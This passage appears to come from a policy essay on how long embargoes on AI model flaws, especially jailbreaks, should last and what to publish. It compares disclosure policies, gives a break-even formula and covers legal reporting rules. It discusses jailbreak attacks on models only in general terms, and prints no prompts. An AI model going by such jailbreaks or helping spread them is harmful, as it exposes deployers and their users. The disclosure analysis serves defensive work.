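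Some researchers give developers no notice. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used an automated attacker to hold 15 conversations with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and four ended in a jailbreak. He told none of the developers before publishing, because the general methods were already well known, and he withheld the exact prompts. That is a sensible way to handle a familiar technique, but sending the prompts to the developers would have taken little time, and a known method can still succeed because of a gap that one developer hasn't noticed.

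These cases are too few to show how long an embargo on a model flaw should last. None of them involved waiting for a developer to finish retraining.

### Fixed dates

An invented case makes the main positions easier to compare. Suppose someone reports a jailbreak, and the developer can have a filter ready 21 days after the report and a better model trained and tested 98 days after it.

Project Zero favors publishing flaws on a fixed date. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and they found that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero reports better results with deadlines. Of the 1,927 bugs it had reported under a 90-day limit since February 2015, vendors fixed 85% in time and another 12% within a 14-day grace period. The team published 60 bugs, or 3%, without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years,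 and another doubled how often it released security updates. Other things changed in those years, so the deadline may not be the only cause, but vendors had more than a decade to improve without one.

A fixed date also avoids negotiation. According to Silvanovich, Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't keep discussing each one with the vendor. The team will still track whether bugs are fixed, but the disclosure date won't depend on it. That would be an advantage for model flaws, since a developer could argue for months about whether a 95% success rate for its filter is good enough.

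For the hypothetical jailbreak, the filter would be ready within any of Project Zero's limits, including the upcoming 30-day limit. The retrained model would miss them all. It would be eight days late even under the current limit, and Project Zero has abolished the grace period that used to cover such cases.

Publishing before the root fix is riskier for a jailbreak than for the bugs Project Zero discusses. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed bugs barely helps attackers, because each report usually describes only one part of an attack. Turning that part into a working attack takes skill and money, and people with both could usually find another bug. But a universal jailbreak may already be a complete attack that someone with no technical skill can paste into a chat window. A fixed disclosure date for a jailbreak therefore makes sense only if the reporter can publish something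 less than the full prompt.

Vendors raised other problems when Project Zero asked them about shorter deadlines. They mainly feared that an immediate change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that staff would rush to fix the bugs with the shortest deadlines, even if others were worse, and that a vendor that saw no chance of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich gives these warnings as the reason for shortening the period in stages.

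All of these warnings apply to AI developers, and the last seems particularly serious. A fixed deadline encourages whatever remedy can be finished in time, which for a model flaw is likely to be a filter. A developer that can't retrain a model in 30 days therefore has a reason to build a filter and treat the flaw as fixed.

The developer may also deny that there is anything to fix. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't issue a patch, the team publishes the details immediately, since the vendor has in effect said that the bug is not a security problem. DeepSeek gave CERT/CC a similar answer in the 2025 jailbreak case. Immediate publication puts useful pressure on a vendor that dismisses reports too easily. But if the jailbreak produces weapons advice, the public would suffer for the developer's mistake, and the reporter would do better to take the case to a coordinator or a government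 body.

### Dates that depend on severity

Anthropic's new policy gives vendors 15 fewer days to fix serious bugs than other bugs. The case for this is that vendors have a limited number of engineers. If everything is due in 30 days, they may fix the easy bugs first and leave the dangerous ones until last. With a shorter deadline for serious bugs, they would know to start with those.

Silvanovich rejects basing the date on severity. A more severe bug can do more damage, but attackers are no more likely to find it. A vendor can reasonably leave a minor bug for later, but Project Zero wants its dates to reflect the chance that attackers will find the bug. She adds that the team reports only bugs with substantial severity and a demonstrated effect on security, so it needs severity categories less than an organisation that reports everything.

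The parties can also disagree about a bug's severity rating. When they do, Anthropic generally accepts the vendor's assessment unless there is credible evidence of attacks. A vendor can therefore gain 15 days by rating a bug as medium. This is unlikely to cause much trouble in ordinary software because the gain is small.

Setting the embargo's length by severity would cause more trouble with models than with other software, because the severity of a model flaw depends heavily on the product that uses the model. The developer may rate the flaw by its effect in typical use and give a hospital's supplier the same date as everyone else. For the hypothetical jailbreak, choosing between 30 and 45 days would make no difference, because both dates fall after the filter is ready at 21 days and before the model is fixed at 98.

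### Dates that depend on the remedy

Another approach is to let the embargo last as long as the fix takes, since no single length suits both a one-line change and a redesigned processor. The companies working on fixes for Spectre needed much longer than 90 days, and even Project Zero agreed to the longer embargo.

The policies differ in how the availability of a fix affects the embargo. When OpenAI receives a report, it starts discussing a disclosure date only after it has a mitigation. Anthropic keeps its standard periods but reserves the right to adjust them for findings of "exceptional remediation complexity". Transluce asks at the outset whether a feasible fix exists, and may give no advance notice if the problem is an unsolved scientific one. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, Linux's developers prefer to release a fix as soon as it is ready, but will hold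 it for up to seven days from then, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that others can test it and prepare to install it.

Linux's method is worth copying for the last stage of a model embargo, when hosts and high-stakes deployers are installing a finished filter. But it sets no time limit on the work before the fix exists, when delays tend to happen. PHP's developers knew about the first signs of their flaw in 2024 and had no outside deadline until 2026.

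Deadlines slip even with a policy in place. Anthropic admitted in November that it was still holding serious reports that had passed its own 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers 30 more days before publishing. Zorz (2026) noted in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the overdue flaws had already outlasted a limit three times as long as the new 30-day one. The workload is part of the explanation. By 2 November Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Many reports may have been recent, and Anthropic may not have heard about every patch, but finding bugs has become much faster than fixing them.

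In the invented case, the embargo lasts 21 days if the parties wait for the filter and at least 98 days if they wait for retraining, after which some deployers would need months to move to the new model. A rule that the embargo lasts "until there is a remedy" therefore needs to specify which remedy. The developer has an interest in choosing the slower one, because it postpones bad publicity, and knows far more than the reporter about how long each would take. This is a good reason to set an upper limit on the embargo as well.

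### No embargo for flaws found with AI

The most radical position is that flaws found with AI tools should have no embargo. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, raised the idea in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), posted on 28 April to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. He wrote that his projects were receiving a seemingly endless stream of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could find the same bugs and to give up on keeping them secret.

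Bachmeyer (2026) agreed the same day. He argued that if a model can find a bug for a well-meaning researcher, it can also find it for an attacker, so projects should consider any bug found this way already public. A day later Stanley wrote that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but that handling so many reports in private led to accidental leaks. Overworked developers were also using public AI services to write fixes for bugs still under embargo. He added that many more people could help if the projects worked in public.

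Several people gave evidence of rediscovery. Bachmeyer quoted Clemens Lang, an engineer at Red Hat, who had seen separate groups using language models report the same issue while it was still under embargo. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux...*, reports to the Linux project's private security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in two years. Most were valid, but many were duplicates. Torvalds, who created Linux, concluded that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". In May 2026 the project began requiring people to report these bugs publicly but leave out the code that triggers them, which maintainers can request in private.

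Anthropic and Project Zero accept the same premise but draw a milder conclusion. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve and no longer expects a bug to stay private for months, so it has shortened its embargoes but kept them. The PHP case fits Anthropic's expectation, since Wiz and Chainguard each found at least one of the flaws during the embargo.

People on the list also defended embargoes, and Stanley passed on some arguments from colleagues. Business licences for AI services often promise that one customer's data won't reach another, and even where a provider does train on users' conversations, the information takes about six months to reach a new model. Searching for bugs with these models is also slow and expensive, so the claim that someone else could find the same bug may mean only that anyone could find any bug with enough time and money. That last argument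 was probably stronger in April, because models have since become more capable.

Joshua Peisach (2026), writing on the Linux developers' list in *Documentation*, made what seems to be the strongest objection. Even when anyone could find a bug, few people have, and an announcement alerts everyone. He cited Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that became public without a patch after its embargo broke and had its own website. Public reports make sense when a fix arrives within days, but if it takes longer, attackers can use them to find the flaw before it is fixed.

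Stanley didn't adopt the radical rule. He decided to keep reminding his colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about using public AI services during embargoes.

The best argument for having no embargo is that publication brings in outside help, but this does not apply when a closed model needs retraining. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose a fix, whereas only the developer can retrain a closed model. Immediate publication makes more sense for an open-weight model, because outsiders could write filters and publish repaired versions. In the hypothetical case, it would leave people without even a filter for 21 days, and the developer would finish no sooner.

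The argument about rediscovery still applies, but its strength depends more on the model than on whether the finder used AI. Keeping one jailbreak secret achieves very little if an attacker can find another for about $58, as Timm and colleagues could for Grok 4.5. Working universal jailbreaks are rare for the better-defended models, so keeping one secret is more useful. A rule based on the use of AI would treat both kinds of model alike, and it would soon cover almost every report, because most researchers now use AI somewhere in their work.

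### Working out when secrecy stops helping

The parties can put their disagreement about rediscovery in numbers. They need to estimate how quickly an attacker is likely to find the flaw and how much harm deployers could prevent if they knew about it.

Let h be the chance that someone hostile independently finds the flaw on any given day. The chance that nobody hostile has found it by day t is then (1 − h)^t. Let H be the harm that attackers would do each day if they had the flaw and deployers didn't know about it. While the flaw stays secret, the expected harm on day t is:

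H × [1 − (1 − h)^t]

If the parties publish, every attacker has the flaw at once, but deployers can protect themselves and prevent a share d of the harm. The expected harm each day is then:

H × (1 − d)

Secrecy is better on day t as long as the first amount is smaller, which means as long as (1 − h)^t is greater than d. Taking logarithms gives the day on which secrecy stops being better:

t = ln(d) / ln(1 − h)

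The table is an illustration, and the inputs are invented.

| Share of harm that public notice would prevent (d) | Last day on which secrecy does less harm, if h = 1% | Last day on which secrecy does less harm, if h = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About day 69 | About day 23 |
| 80% | About day 22 | About day 7 |

Suppose that deployers could prevent half the harm and that h is 3%. The parties should publish on about day 23 if the developer hasn't finished by then. In the hypothetical case, the filter would arrive two days before that. If they had no filter and waited until day 98 for the retrained model, the chance that someone hostile would know of the flaw by then would be about 95%.

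The daily harm H appears on both sides and cancels out, so within the model Silvanovich is right that severity shouldn't set the date. Retraining time appears on neither side and only determines whether a remedy arrives before the break-even day.

The formula gives the best day to publish when the parties can choose any day. If they could only publish immediately or stay silent until a remedy arrived, they would have to compare the total harm over the whole period. With d at 50% and h at 1%, silence would do less total harm for any remedy that arrived within about 159 days. The parties can always publish partway through, so a developer would be wrong to use this larger number to argue for a long embargo.

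The result depends on several assumptions, and some of them could overturn it.

The formula assumes that one hostile discoverer would do as much harm as attackers in general would if everyone knew about the flaw. But a criminal who finds a jailbreak may keep it private and use it sparingly, while publication gives it to everyone. Suppose that a lone discoverer would do only 40% of the harm that attackers in general would do, and that public notice would prevent half of the harm from attackers in general. Publication would then lead to 50% of the maximum harm and secrecy to at most 40%, so it would be better to keep the flaw secret until there was a remedy, however long that took.

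Attackers may also know about the flaw before the embargo starts. If there is a 20% chance that they do, and public notice would prevent 80% of the harm, the break-even day is day zero. Bachmeyer essentially takes this position, but puts the chance close to certainty instead of at 20%.

The formula also assumes that deployers hear nothing until publication. If the developer privately warned some of them, and those warnings prevented 30% of the harm, the break-even day for d = 50% and h = 3% would move from day 23 to about day 41. But telling more deployers would make leaks more likely, which has the same effect as raising h, so the break-even day would move by less.

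Finally, h probably isn't constant. It rises when a better model comes out or someone hints at the flaw, and an easy flaw is more likely to be found in the first days than later. Nobody has measured h for model flaws. Estimating it from the 13 days between Calif's and Wiz's reports would give roughly 8% a day for PHP, which would put the break-even day at about day 8 for d = 50%. But that is a single famous case, and Wiz was not hostile.

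Even with rough inputs, the calculation distinguishes flaws that a severity score would group together. If a flaw lets outsiders trick an assistant into leaking customer records, deployers can disconnect the assistant from the records, so d is high and the embargo should last days or a few weeks. If a universal jailbreak makes a general chatbot give weapons advice, deployers can do much less with a warning. With d at 10%, break-even comes at about day 76 if h = 3% and about day 229 if h = 1%. If the model is so weakly defended that attackers can easily find new jailbreaks, h is very high and a long embargo protects almost nobody in either case.

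Thirty days is a sensible first proposal for most model flaws that need retraining. Anthropic built its Fable 5 classifier in 18 days or less, so 30 days should usually leave time to build a filter and let hosts install it. If the filter isn't ready, or if a public warning would do little for deployers, the parties could extend the embargo once, to Transluce's 60 days. The developer should have to show progress on the filter to get the extension, and slow retraining shouldn't count as a reason to extend. Retraining can continue after the embargo ends, and the developer can give the expected completion date in the advisory.

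## Deciding what to publish, and when to end an embargo early

When an embargo ends, the parties don't have to publish everything at once. A full advisory contains four kinds of information: that a flaw exists, what deployers should do, how severe the flaw is, and how it works. In ordinary software these are usually published together, because the patch reveals most of them. Silvanovich writes that language models have cut the time attackers need to turn a patch into a working attack almost to zero. She thinks withholding the details after a patch is released gives users a false sense of secrecy.

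A developer can add a filter on its own servers without releasing a public patch. Attackers who already use the technique will notice that it has stopped working, but others learn very little. The parties to a model embargo can therefore publish the four kinds of information on different dates.

| What to publish | Who gains | What attackers learn | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists, and in which product | Deployers, who can free up staff and question their suppliers | Where to look | Soon after the report, unless the hint would give the flaw away |
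| What deployers should do | Deployers and their users | Sometimes, which part of a product is exposed | As soon as deployers can do something useful |
| How severe the flaw is | Deployers deciding what to do first, and buyers comparing products | Whether the flaw is worth looking for | With the advice |
| How the flaw works | Other developers, people who build filters, and researchers who check the fix | How to attack | In general terms once a mitigation is in place; exact prompts later or never |

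Advice to deployers matters most, and it often goes wrong. In the libwebp case, anyone could read the repaired code, but the public catalogue didn't name the library that companies had to update. After the PHP leak, the most often repeated stopgap applied to only one of the two flaws.

Severity is the easiest part to dispute, because the developer usually has the best evidence and an interest in a low rating. The US order of June 2026 covered Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, as well as Fable 5. Willison (2026) noted at the time that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak in Mythos and classed the bypass behind the order as potentially narrow. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders could do little to check. A severity rating would be more credible if it came from a coordinator or a government testing body that had tried the attack.

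### Announcing a flaw before there is a fix

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced flaws separately from their technical details, under a policy it calls Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a bug, the team publishes who received the report, which product it concerns, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). The policy began as a trial, and the team kept it when it changed its deadlines in November 2026.

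The policy targets what Willis calls the upstream patch gap, the time between a supplier finishing a fix and the companies that build on its product adding it to theirs. The ordinary patch gap begins later, when users can get the fix. Project Zero had been finding many bugs in chips and their drivers, where the upstream delay was long. A phone maker that sees its graphics chip on the list can ask the chip company when to expect a fix and set aside time to test it.

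Warning the phone maker privately would also work, but Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with affected third parties because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A public list gives everyone the same limited notice and avoids the complaint that large customers hear first.

The obvious objection is that the list tips off attackers. On the day of the announcement, woodruffw, a commenter on Hacker News, argued this well. A small, stable open-source project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could concern security, so anyone who knows a fix is coming can watch for it, identify it at once and race to build an attack before users update.

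Willis answered the general objection by saying that Project Zero releases nothing that would materially help someone find the bug, and that by now nobody should be surprised that software has vulnerabilities. He conceded that a vendor with no downstream companies would get unwelcome attention for a problem only it could solve, but said such vendors were a minority of those receiving the team's reports.

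His reply works well for software the size of Windows, where knowing that a bug exists barely narrows the search. It works less well for the small projects woodruffw had in mind. It has probably also weakened since 2025, because models have made it easier to find a bug from a hint like the one Chainguard had about PHP.

It is also hard to tell whether the policy has narrowed the gap. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, as updated on 3 November 2026, listed 57 closed reports from that year. Only 11 of them had a date on which the team knew that a user's device had received the fix. The page shows more clearly who is late. Six reports had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them for Google's own Android and Pixel products.

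A similar list for foundation models would reveal less in one respect, since most people already assume that any model has some jailbreak. For the same reason, an entry naming only the model and the date would be of little use to deployers. They would also need to know the route of access and the kind of harm, for example that the flaw affects assistants with access to customer records. Those details would help attackers more, so they should be withheld until deployers can act on them. Listing every jailbreak would also produce so many entries that deployers would stop reading them.

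### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies' joint statement, published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), announced the weaknesses and their remedy but withheld almost everything else, including the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

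The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so nobody can patch them. The remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that the US standards agency NIST adopted to withstand quantum computers. These rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own move to take several more years, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems earlier. A deployer with a badly flawed model is in a similar position, because the old version will stay flawed and replacing it takes months.

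The public learned about the problem in stages. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their migration and said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Late that night eight companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Cloudflare, urged all organisations to migrate as soon as possible.

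People began guessing at the missing details almost immediately. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected several of these guesses on 3 December. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and the NSA had mentioned no advance in quantum computers. He thought that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed, and that RSA might serve as a stopgap.

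Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed this. If Valsorda is right, withholding the algorithms' names kept them secret for about a day. If he is wrong, some organisations may be replacing the wrong systems first.

The gap in information caused other problems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes the process as messy and confusing, and says people online predicted that banks and large parts of the internet would be exposed within days or weeks. Some of the confusion came from separate Anthropic papers reporting theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum algorithms, and the joint statement had to explain that the two discoveries were unrelated.

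Much of this was avoidable. The NSA warned of a significant threat in its notice, British officials said the next day that there was no immediate threat, and the joint statement included the same assurance two days after that. The government could have included that assurance in the first notice, since it would not have helped an attacker.

The decision to give an early warning still seems right. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so data that organisations send before they switch may stay exposed permanently. DiMolfetta (2026) also reported, in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Organisations can stop buying it without knowing which algorithm is weak. Some people may have acted on the warning alone. Tsai also records that,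 within hours, the owners of four wallets from bitcoin's earliest days moved 50 coins from each to a safer type of address, though the timing could be a coincidence.

Withholding the names also hurt defenders less than it usually would, because the advice is to replace all the older algorithms anyway. The names matter mainly to organisations that can't replace everything at once and have to choose an order. Withholding the name of a flawed model or tool is more harmful, because a deployer may have no sensible way to respond without it.

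### Flaws that nobody can patch

The hardest decisions concern open-weight models, because their developers can't update the copies that people have downloaded. No complete fix will be available when an embargo ends, and attackers can use anything the parties publish for as long as the copies exist.

As an exception, Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as specific details that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It says this applies especially to open-weight models and other systems where a patch isn't feasible. It may also give developers and hosts more detail than it gives the public. Separately, it may withhold some of its attack prompts so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the flaw or only blocked the examples it was shown.

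MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, had to settle the same question in practice, since all eight systems in its jailbreak benchmark are open-weight. Maple and colleagues list five factors for deciding what to release about a weakness:

| Factor | What it means for an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the outcome could be. It doesn't depend on how people obtained the model |
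| Transferability | Whether the attack also works on hosted models, whose developers could still block it |
| Scalability | Whether one prompt works for many people and many requests without extra effort |
| Patchability | Low, because old copies stay in use |
| Downstream consequences | Which products and fine-tuned versions inherit the weakness |

The factors don't come with weights or a formula, so the more useful guidance is how the group applied them. It treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result, and it judged each item by the worst realistic harm it could do rather than the typical harm. It also asked whether a lack of information or a lack of physical materials was mainly holding attackers back. If attackers already have the knowledge and lack only the materials, a published jailbreak adds little.

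The group published an overall grade for each system and, for each kind of harm, the average result across all eight systems. It withheld the prompts, the code and the identity of the attacks. It also withheld each system's results on each kind of harm, partly because it could not calculate reliable margins of error for them. There were only 24 starting prompts per kind of harm, and the automated judges made more errors than the group's target allowed. For weapons of mass destruction, the group expects never to publish anything more detailed than the average.

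For child sexual exploitation it decided the opposite, after child-safety experts advised that results for each system would help the organisations that respond to such abuse. It expects to publish those results in later versions, once it can report margins of error. Authorised auditors can examine the full evidence, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks.

However, averages across eight systems don't help a buyer choose between them. A company picking an open-weight model for a school needs to know how that model handles sexual content, and the overall grade may hide a weakness there. For what it calls behavioural flaws, one of Transluce's tests for publishing is whether public knowledge would help consumers pick safer products without giving much help to malicious people. FAR.AI went further for jailbreaks and launched a public ranking of models' safeguards in July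 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported a hundredfold gap between the best and worst protected models.

There is a precedent for telling buyers everything about a flaw. In June 2026, the security researchers Paradigm Shift published an attack on some iPhones that uses a hardware flaw no software update can fix, according to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026). Owners who learn about the flaw can buy a newer phone. If the researchers had kept it quiet, owners would have wrongly believed that an update could protect their phones.

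The comparison holds for some model flaws and fails for others, depending on who chooses the model. If outsiders can trick an assistant into leaking customer records, publishing the flaw lets the deployer, who chose the model, switch to another, even if nobody ever patches the old one. If a jailbreak makes a model give weapons advice, the attacker chooses the model and will still download the flawed copy even if a thousand companies switch to something safer. Buyers' interest in safer products is therefore a strong argument for full publication in the first case. In the second, it supports publishing a grade or a ranking, which buyers can use without seeing the jailbreak prompts.

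In July 2026 a researcher faced a version of the second case. He said he had a jailbreak that worked on all the leading models and might be impossible to patch fully, and he withheld it. Keeping the prompt from the public makes sense if he was right, since publishing it would have let attackers use it against every developer's models at once. But announcing a very severe flaw without evidence or advice leaves deployers unable to either act on the claim or dismiss it.

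The available test results don't settle whether he was right, because the tests Timm and colleagues ran that month left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers. "Impossible to patch fully" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because it is true of most jailbreaks and developers can still block many of the ways to use one.

Maple and colleagues suggest ways to handle evidence that is too dangerous to publish, including timestamped submissions, secure storage and third-party checks. A researcher could deposit the prompt with CERT/CC or a government testing institute, send it to every affected developer, and let the institute say publicly whether it worked and on which models. The researcher would keep the credit for the discovery, and deployers would get a severity rating they could trust.

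Keeping a prompt secret permanently need not conflict with the principle that embargoes must not postpone publication indefinitely because, as CERT/CC stresses, nobody has to publish when an embargo ends. The parties can end the embargo on the agreed date, publish the flaw's existence, the advice and the severity, and separately decide to withhold the exact prompt.

### When an embargo should end early

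An embargo can fail before its end date because someone outside it finds the flaw, a participant leaks it, or attackers aren't bound by the agreement. CERT/CC's *Early Termination*, another part of the Vultron protocol, sets out when an embargo "shall" end early (a requirement), "should" end early (a strong recommendation), or "may" end early (the parties' choice).

| What happens | Vultron's rule | Difficulty with a model flaw |
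|---|---|---|
| Information about the flaw, or attack code, becomes public | It shall end immediately | People post jailbreaks all the time, so someone has to judge whether a post shows the same flaw |
| There is evidence of active attacks | It should end early | For a hosted model, the developer and hosts hold most of the evidence |
| There is evidence that adversaries have attack code | It should end early | A jailbreak prompt is its own attack code |
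| There is evidence that adversaries know the technical details | It may end early | Anyone who knows the technique can often write the prompt |
| A quorum of vendors is ready to release fixes | It may end early | No vendor may have a root fix |

A strict reading of the first rule would prohibit Reporting Transparency, because a public notice that a bug exists is information about the bug. Project Zero regards a bare announcement as very different from a detailed disclosure. Parties that want to publish in stages should therefore specify in their agreement which facts count as public information and which they plan to release before the full details. Under its current policy, Project Zero publishes the details immediately if another party has already done so. Silvanovich's announcement leaves that decision to the team's discretion.

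The PHP flaws were public by Tuesday evening, so under Vultron the embargo should have ended that day, but the maintainers were still free to hold the patch until Wednesday for the distributors. Chainguard also did less wrong under these rules than Adermann suggested, because any participant may leave an embargo. But a participant that leaves should tell the others whether it will keep respecting the embargo, and by Adermann's account Chainguard didn't.

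The PHP parties also disagreed about whether probing counted as exploitation. This dispute would be harder to resolve for a model flaw because outsiders can't see the traffic. A developer can search its logs for the reported technique, but it has a reason not to, since finding the technique would shorten its own deadline. The embargo terms should therefore require the developer to search at agreed intervals and to tell the reporter and the coordinator what it finds. Hosts should do the same once they know about the flaw. Developers that keep no logs for privacy reasons can't run these searches, which is a reason to accept a shorter embargo from the start.

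Vultron distinguishes attackers who have attack code from those who only know the details of a flaw. This makes sense for software, where building an attack from a description can take weeks, but with many jailbreaks it takes minutes. If the parties have good evidence that attackers understand the technique, they should usually treat the case as if attackers had the prompt.

Even when attackers are already using a flaw, ending the embargo completely isn't always the best response. If one criminal group is using a jailbreak and deployers can do almost nothing about it, publishing the prompt would spread the harm to other deployers' users. Vultron's rule for ending embargoes uses the word "should", so the parties can depart from it for a good reason. They could publish in stages, announcing the flaw, its severity and any useful advice on the day they confirm the attacks, and withholding the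 method until a filter is running. Where deployers can protect themselves, for example by disconnecting a tool, the parties should immediately tell them everything they need to do so.

CERT/CC advises participants to have contingency plans. For a model flaw, these should include an advisory drafted in the first week, a rough filter that the developer can switch on even if it causes some false alarms, and one person with authority to publish at night or on a weekend. The parties should also agree in advance on how to describe the flaw's severity, to avoid contradictory messages like those about cryptography on 2 and 3 December.

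### What a quorum means without a root fix

CERT/CC doesn't expect every vendor to be ready before an embargo ends. In a large case, waiting for the last few vendors eventually does more harm than letting the others deliver their fixes. CERT/CC says there is no solid formula for when to end the embargo, but suggests considering the market share of the vendors that are ready compared with the rest, how fixes reach deployers through the supply chain, and the possible effect on critical infrastructure, public safety or national security.

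These rules assume that a vendor either has a fix or doesn't. With a model flaw, every developer may have a partial filter while none has a retrained model. If "ready" means a root fix, the quorum may not form before the embargo ends. The parties therefore need to define "ready" as having a mitigation that meets an agreed standard, such as blocking 95% of attempts in a test that includes variations on the reported prompt. The coordinator should run the same test on every developer's service, because otherwise each developer will choose a test that its own filter passes.

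The count should then be the number of protected users. Suppose three developers' models share a flaw and serve 60%, 30% and 10% of users, and the first two developers have filters that pass the test. By market share alone, 90% of users are protected. But if the largest developer also sells its model through a cloud host that hasn't installed the filter, and a third of its users come through that host, only 70% are protected.

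Whether 90% is enough depends again on who chooses the model. If the flaw leaks customers' records, each filter protects the customers behind it regardless of what the other developers do. Ending the embargo at 90% also lets the remaining deployers disconnect their tools. If the flaw produces weapons advice, attackers will move to the third developer's model, and the filters on the other two will prevent very little unless that model is much less capable. The parties would then have a reason to withhold the method until the third developer is ready, though that developer shouldn't be able to delay the others past the agreed end date.

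That reason no longer applies if the third developer's model is so weakly defended that attackers can easily find their own jailbreak. Waiting for such a developer would only delay everyone else.

The parties should exclude people who run their own copies of an open-weight model from the quorum for ending an embargo, because including them would postpone publication forever. They should still consider these people when deciding how much of the method to publish. They should also set the block rate a filter must reach before any test results arrive, because a developer whose filter blocks 88% of attempts would otherwise have a reason to argue for a threshold of 85%.

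## Legal reporting deadlines that run during an embargo

An embargo can't override the law, so a developer that has agreed to 30 days of secrecy may still have to report the flaw to a government agency within 24 hours. The report doesn't have to end the embargo, because most laws that set such deadlines require confidential notice to an authority rather than publication. The parties should work out at the start who might owe such a report, and their agreement should expressly allow it.

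The laws differ most in what starts the reporting period. The table shows how each one applies to the same situation: a researcher has reported a flaw in a model that a developer serves to deployers, and nobody has yet exploited the flaw or been harmed by it.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Does the unexploited flaw count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and hardware, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Evidence that an attacker has exploited a vulnerability | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | No |
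| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the European Commission's AI Office | A serious incident, such as a death | 2 to 15 days under the code | No, but the code may require an updated safety report |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No |
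| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rule | Makers of software and hardware, to the industry ministry | Learning of a vulnerability | 2 days | Yes, if a model flaw is a vulnerability |

### Exploited vulnerabilities

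The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products already on the market, while most of its other requirements start in December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours. It must describe the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do, within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available.

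The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. If ethical hackers report a flaw through a bounty programme and nothing suggests that anyone has abused it, the manufacturer does not have to report it. Most embargoes on model flaws would therefore begin without a reporting deadline under the Act.

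The clock can start at any point after that, for example when a developer searches its logs and finds that someone is using the reported technique. But according to the Commission's FAQs, the reporting duty doesn't oblige manufacturers to monitor for exploitation, so a developer that never looks may never become aware of it and never have to report. The embargo terms should require regular log searches anyway, and these make it harder to avoid the duty this way.

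The CRA's coverage of a hosted model depends on how people use it. According to the Commission's FAQs, the CRA doesn't cover standalone online services, so a developer that only sells access through an API probably has no duty to report. But remote processing counts as part of a product when the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product couldn't work without it. A developer's own phone app is a product, so the CRA probably also covers the model that answers the app's users from the developer's servers. A flaw in that model could then be reportable because of the app but not because of the API.

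Deployers that sell software in the EU may have their own reporting deadlines. When a component contains an exploited vulnerability, the Commission expects both the component's maker and the manufacturer that built it into a product to report, unless nobody could exploit the vulnerability in that product. It is less clear when a model hosted by another company counts as a component. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 distinguishes cloud processing that belongs to a product from external dependencies, according to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission publishes implementation guidance*. If a hosted model does count, a developer that warns 500 deployers of an ongoing attack could start a separate 24-hour deadline for each of them, so the warning should include the facts they need for their reports.

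The CRA's duty to tell users is the part of the law most likely to break an embargo. A manufacturer that learns of active exploitation must inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them how to protect themselves. The law sets no deadline in hours, but the national response team may tell users itself if the manufacturer is too slow. A notice to every user of a popular app is public in practice, but it doesn't have to explain how the attack works, so the parties can still withhold the prompt.

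### Incidents that have already caused harm

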